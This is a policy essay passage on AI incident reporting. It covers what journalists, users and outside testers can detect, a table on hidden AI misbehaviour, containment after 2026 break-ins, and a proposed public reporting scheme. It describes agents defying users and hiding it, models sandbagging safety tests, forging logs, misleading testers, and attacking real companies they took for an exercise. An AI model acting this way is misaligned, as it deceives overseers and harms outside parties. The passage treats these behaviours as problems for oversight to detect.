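Outside discoveries can help a regulator estimate how honestly a developer reports incidents. Suppose journalists, victims and testers find 20 incidents that the developer had a legal duty to report, and it had already reported 15 of them to the regulator. The developer appears to have reported about 75% of its reportable incidents.

That estimate is likely to be too high for hidden incidents. A company has the most reason to report events that outsiders will probably discover anyway, and the comparison includes only events that outsiders found. A company that reported every break-in at another company but no cases of deception during training would get a perfect score. Only someone with access to the company's logs could measure how many hidden incidents it failed to report.

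The next table compares what each outside method could reveal about four kinds of behaviour, assuming that the developer discloses nothing.

| Behaviour | News databases | Users' posts | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released agent defies its user and hides it | Rarely, unless the harm is newsworthy | Yes, if the user notices and posts | Yes, if their tests provoke it |
| An unreleased model breaks into another company | Yes, if the victim or a journalist traces it | Unlikely | No, without access to the model |
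| A released model deliberately fails a safety test | No | No | Possibly, by comparing several tests |
| An unreleased model forges its developer's logs | No | No | No, without access to the model and logs |

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found many cases of models lying to users, but none of a model deliberately underperforming in a test or pretending to share its trainers' aims. Those behaviours arise in testing and training, which users never see.

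Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. An outside tester who is unaware of this may falsely reassure a developer.

Better containment could also reduce what outsiders learn. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) describes how developers moved quickly to lock down their test environments after the break-ins of summer 2026. Verma argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. A sealed environment that stops an agent from reaching another company prevents harm, but it also leaves no victim who might report the attempt. The number of public incidents could then fall even if agents tried to escape as often as before.

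### Reporting on released models and open agents

American reporting laws focus on frontier developers, but warning signs may show up first in products that anyone can use. During the Centre's study, users posted several examples of released models that wrongly assumed they were in a test. In one, Gemini decided to agree with the user's good points to look objective. Months later, Anthropic found that its models had attacked real companies that they treated as part of an exercise. The posts showed that models confuse tests with reality outside the laboratory too, although they could not have predicted those break-ins.

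Another reason to look beyond frontier developers, according to Matias and Zhang, is the number of agents already in use. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. Half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Meta's Muse, an agent system released in September, quickly reached more than four million users.

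They also cite a worm, a program that spreads from one computer to another, which researchers at the University of Toronto built in June 2026 with publicly available models. It adapts its strategy as it spreads. The worm shows that open models can do serious damage, but it is weak evidence of misalignment because people designed it to spread. A reporting form would need to record who gave an agent its goal, so that officials could distinguish misalignment from behavior that people intended.

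Frontier developers have the most capable models months before anyone else, so deception that requires great skill should appear first in their laboratories, where users' reports can't reveal it. The most capable models also pose the greatest danger if misaligned. These are reasons to start with frontier developers and keep strict duties on them, but not to ignore everyone else, because less capable agents may make the clumsy attempts at deception that are easiest to recognise.

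The businesses that run agents would often have to file these reports, because they have the logs and know what they told the agents to do. Most such businesses have no safety staff, so a long form with a short deadline would produce little of value. Matias and Zhang also call for common standards on what a report should contain.

Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare with their own work, lets patients report suspected reactions to medicines. The regulator can't confirm every report, but a cluster can reveal a problem worth investigating. An equivalent for AI could accept a shared chat or an agent's log with private details removed, and pass clusters of similar cases to the developer and to outside testers. California's portal for public reports could serve this purpose if the state were required to review them.
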